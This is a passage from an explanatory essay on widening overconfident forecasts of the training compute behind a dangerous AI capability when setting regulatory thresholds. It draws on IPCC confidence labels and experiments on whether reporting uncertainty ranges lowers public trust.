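But if the expert was well calibrated after all, widening the interval and setting the line at 10²⁵·¹ raises the expected loss from 1.1 units to 1.9. That increase of 0.8 units is nearly as large as the loss from wrongly trusting the expert, 1.0. The case for widening therefore has to rest on the evidence on hit rates, not on a general preference for caution. An adviser who thinks the two intervals are equally likely to be right can weight them equally, which puts the line at about 10²⁵·⁷.

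The percentile rule might not give the best answer if a single missed model could cause a catastrophe, because the loss might then hardly depend on how far the threshold was above the requirement. The cost ratio depends on what the threshold triggers, so the same forecast supports a lower threshold for notification than for a ban.

### How climate science reports its ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has handled a similar problem by lowering the stated confidence instead of widening the range. For its Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013 and 2014, its scientists calculated the range that contained the middle 90% of results from climate models. For warming by the end of the century under the highest emissions, that range was 2.6 to 4.8°C. Because the models might share errors, the scientists described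 such ranges only as "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%.

If the range has a 66% chance of containing the truth, the stretch factor for this correction is z(90%) ÷ z(66%), or about 1.7, and a true 90% range would be about 1.8 to 5.6°C. Since "likely" means *at least* 66%, 1.7 is the largest correction the label implies.

An adviser could do the same with the invented forecast by calling 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ a 50% interval. Relabelling the interval requires only the hit rate, while stretching it also requires an assumption about the tails. But the 10th percentile lies outside a 50% interval, so relabelling would not be enough for a regulator who wants it.

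Words such as "likely" also mean different things to different people. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) divided the probability scale from 0 to 1 into four ranges and gave each a phrase, based on how people understand those phrases. This vocabulary communicated probabilities more effectively than the IPCC's. For a threshold, where a factor of ten matters, printing the percentage beside any such word is safest.

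### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The economist Charles Manski (2019) argues in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* that policy analysts routinely give exact predictions and rarely express uncertainty. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives the example of the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost. In 2017, the office predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged in words that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that it publish the 10th and 90th percentiles. A former director of the office told him that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed such uncertainty.

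Some advisers fear that people who see a range will stop trusting the number or whoever produced it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports several experiments on this question. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

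Across four experiments with 4,249 people, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Even on immigration, where opinions were divided, people's existing views did not change how they responded to the uncertainty. In the third experiment, trust in the number did not fall significantly when people saw an estimate with a range, but it did when they saw the range alone. An adviser should therefore give the central estimate as well as the range.

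*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found similar results with 10,519 people in 12 countries. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about COVID-19 deaths. Some saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding ranges to this forecast or to figures for the past week did not significantly change trust in the numbers or in the people who produced them.

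The ranges in these experiments were far narrower than the range of a compute forecast. The highest COVID-19 figure was about three times the lowest, while the top of the stretched compute interval is about 75,000 times the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a range twice as wide as the original, with little effect, but it extended only about 10% either way. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) cites research suggesting that people respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. If policymakers do too, estimators have an incentive to report intervals that are too narrow.

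That incentive may look weaker when an estimate later proves wrong. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 people in the UK imagined an official announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, and the other that it was between 50% and 70% effective because the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. They then read that, according to the best research, the figure was nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell by about a third of a standard deviation more among people who had heard the exact figure.

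The true figure was also outside the range, so giving an honest range may protect an adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be wrong. But the official in the second group also used more cautious language about what the vaccine would achieve, so the range may not explain the whole effect. The experiments tested members of the public, and ministers or regulators might react differently.

### What to put in the report

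A forecast that goes to a regulator should give enough detail for someone else to check it, correct it and know when to replace it. For the invented forecast, the main entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate and interval | 10²⁷ FLOP. The expert's 90% interval is 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. Widened by a factor of 2.4, it is 10²⁴·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁴ |
| Date and conditions | Training methods of December 2026, unfiltered data, and 50 million tokens per task when testing |
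| Weakest factor | How much more training the capability needs beyond the best existing model |
| Track record | None for this expert. Similar 90% intervals contain the truth about half the time |
| Revision trigger | A model completes half of the test tasks, a new estimate of algorithmic progress falls outside the assumed range, or twelve months pass |

The first row gives both intervals because a reader may disagree with the correction. Following international guidance on measurement, Shlyakhter recommends that analysts first work out the uncertainty in the standard way, then apply any safety factor and state it clearly, so that others can reverse it. This also stops an adviser from unknowingly adding a margin for overconfidence when the expert has already added one.

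The date matters because, at sixfold progress a year, a central estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP would be out of date by almost a factor of ten within 15 months. Knowing the weakest factor helps the regulator decide which research to fund. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns against giving policymakers a long list of every uncertainty, and advises scientists to identify those that matter most for the decision and look for options that work well despite them.

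Tying a forecast's revision to test results can catch errors that a fixed review date would miss. Under this rule, the biosecurity experts' forecasts would have been due for revision as soon as someone gave OpenAI's o3 the virology test.

### Objections to wide intervals

An interval of almost five orders of magnitude still distinguishes between the thresholds under discussion, though an official might complain that it is useless. On the stretched forecast, there is a 25% chance that the capability needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP and a 9% chance that it needs less than 10²⁵. On the stated interval, those chances are 5% and about 0.05%. An official who relied on the narrow forecast would therefore miss a substantial risk in choosing between these thresholds.

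The width of the interval also affects how much better information is worth. If the regulator knew the true requirement, it could draw the line there and avoid both costs. Perfect information is therefore worth the expected cost of the best line, which is 1.1 units on the stated interval and 2.6 on the stretched one. Someone who believes the stated interval will undervalue research by a factor of 2.4. Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain that overconfidence has this effect in many decisions about risk, though they also construct a case in which it makes information look *more* valuable.

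Testing existing models can provide some of that information cheaply. Suppose thorough tests show that no model trained with up to 10²⁶ FLOP has the capability, and the regulator takes this as proof that today's methods need more than that. If the regulator then cuts off the part of the forecast below 10²⁶ and recalculates the 10th percentile, the line is about 10²⁶·⁴ from the stated interval and 10²⁶·³ from the stretched one. The disagreement about overconfidence, which had moved the line by a factor of 13, now hardly moves it. In practice, the cut can't be so sharp, because a different training recipe or a larger token budget might reveal the capability in a smaller model. Shlyakhter notes that imprecise outside evidence of this kind should still count.

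Another objection is that a wide enough interval can justify any policy. One person could cite the lower tail to call for a very low limit, and another could cite the upper tail to call for none. Under the percentile rule, both have to state how bad they think each kind of mistake is. The stretched forecast gives about a 2% chance that the capability needs less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a limit there makes sense only if missing dangerous models is about 45 times as bad as overregulating. A critic who wants the limit at 10²⁸ has to believe that overregulating is three times as bad as missing dangerous models.

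These ratios depend on how fat the tails are assumed to be. With the fat tails of energy projections, a line at 10²⁴ would need a ratio of only about 12. In Shlyakhter's example, a 1989 projection of sea-level rise, replacing the bell curve with the tails found in physical measurements raised the probability of a rise of more than 150 centimetres by 2050 about 3,400-fold, to 1.8%. Anyone arguing for a very low limit should therefore show that the case holds under more than one assumption about the tails.

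Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026) reports that Manski, who has long criticised false certainty, sees uncertainty as a reason to treat climate policy like insurance. People insure their homes because they can't predict fires, but they still compare the premium with the possible loss. Similarly, a wide compute interval can justify precautions only if their cost is reasonable given the harm they might prevent.

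Officials may also want a plain answer about whether models below a compute threshold are safe. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gets similar requests about food. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* states that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that scientists can give a plain answer once someone has defined that level. For a compute threshold, the cost ratio defines it. If the ratio is nine to one, the acceptable chance that the capability needs less compute than the threshold is 10%.

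Stretch factors from other fields may not apply to AI, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Students guessing facts about animals, physicists measuring particles and economists projecting energy use have little in common with someone estimating the compute behind a cyberattack. The factors also vary a lot between fields, and people forecasting AI a year ahead needed almost no correction. Shlyakhter accepts that a standard factor ignores the quality of a particular study, which may be much better than average.

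Some evidence suggests that overconfidence carries over between similar tasks. Shlyakhter examined about 200 pairs of repeat measurements of uranium in soil near a former weapons plant in Ohio, and the errors followed much the same pattern as those in nuclear physics. Shlyakhter suggests sorting scientific models into a few groups by how reliable their past uncertainty estimates were, and applying a group's widening factor to models with no track record. A compute forecast for an unseen capability looks more like an energy or population projection than a laboratory measurement, because it concerns the future and depends on what people decide to do.

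Leaving the interval unchanged still means choosing a stretch factor, in this case 1. The AI forecasts that support this choice looked only a year ahead. For a capability that no model has shown, a factor of 2.4 is a reasonable starting point, and advisers should replace it once the outcomes of enough compute forecasts are known.
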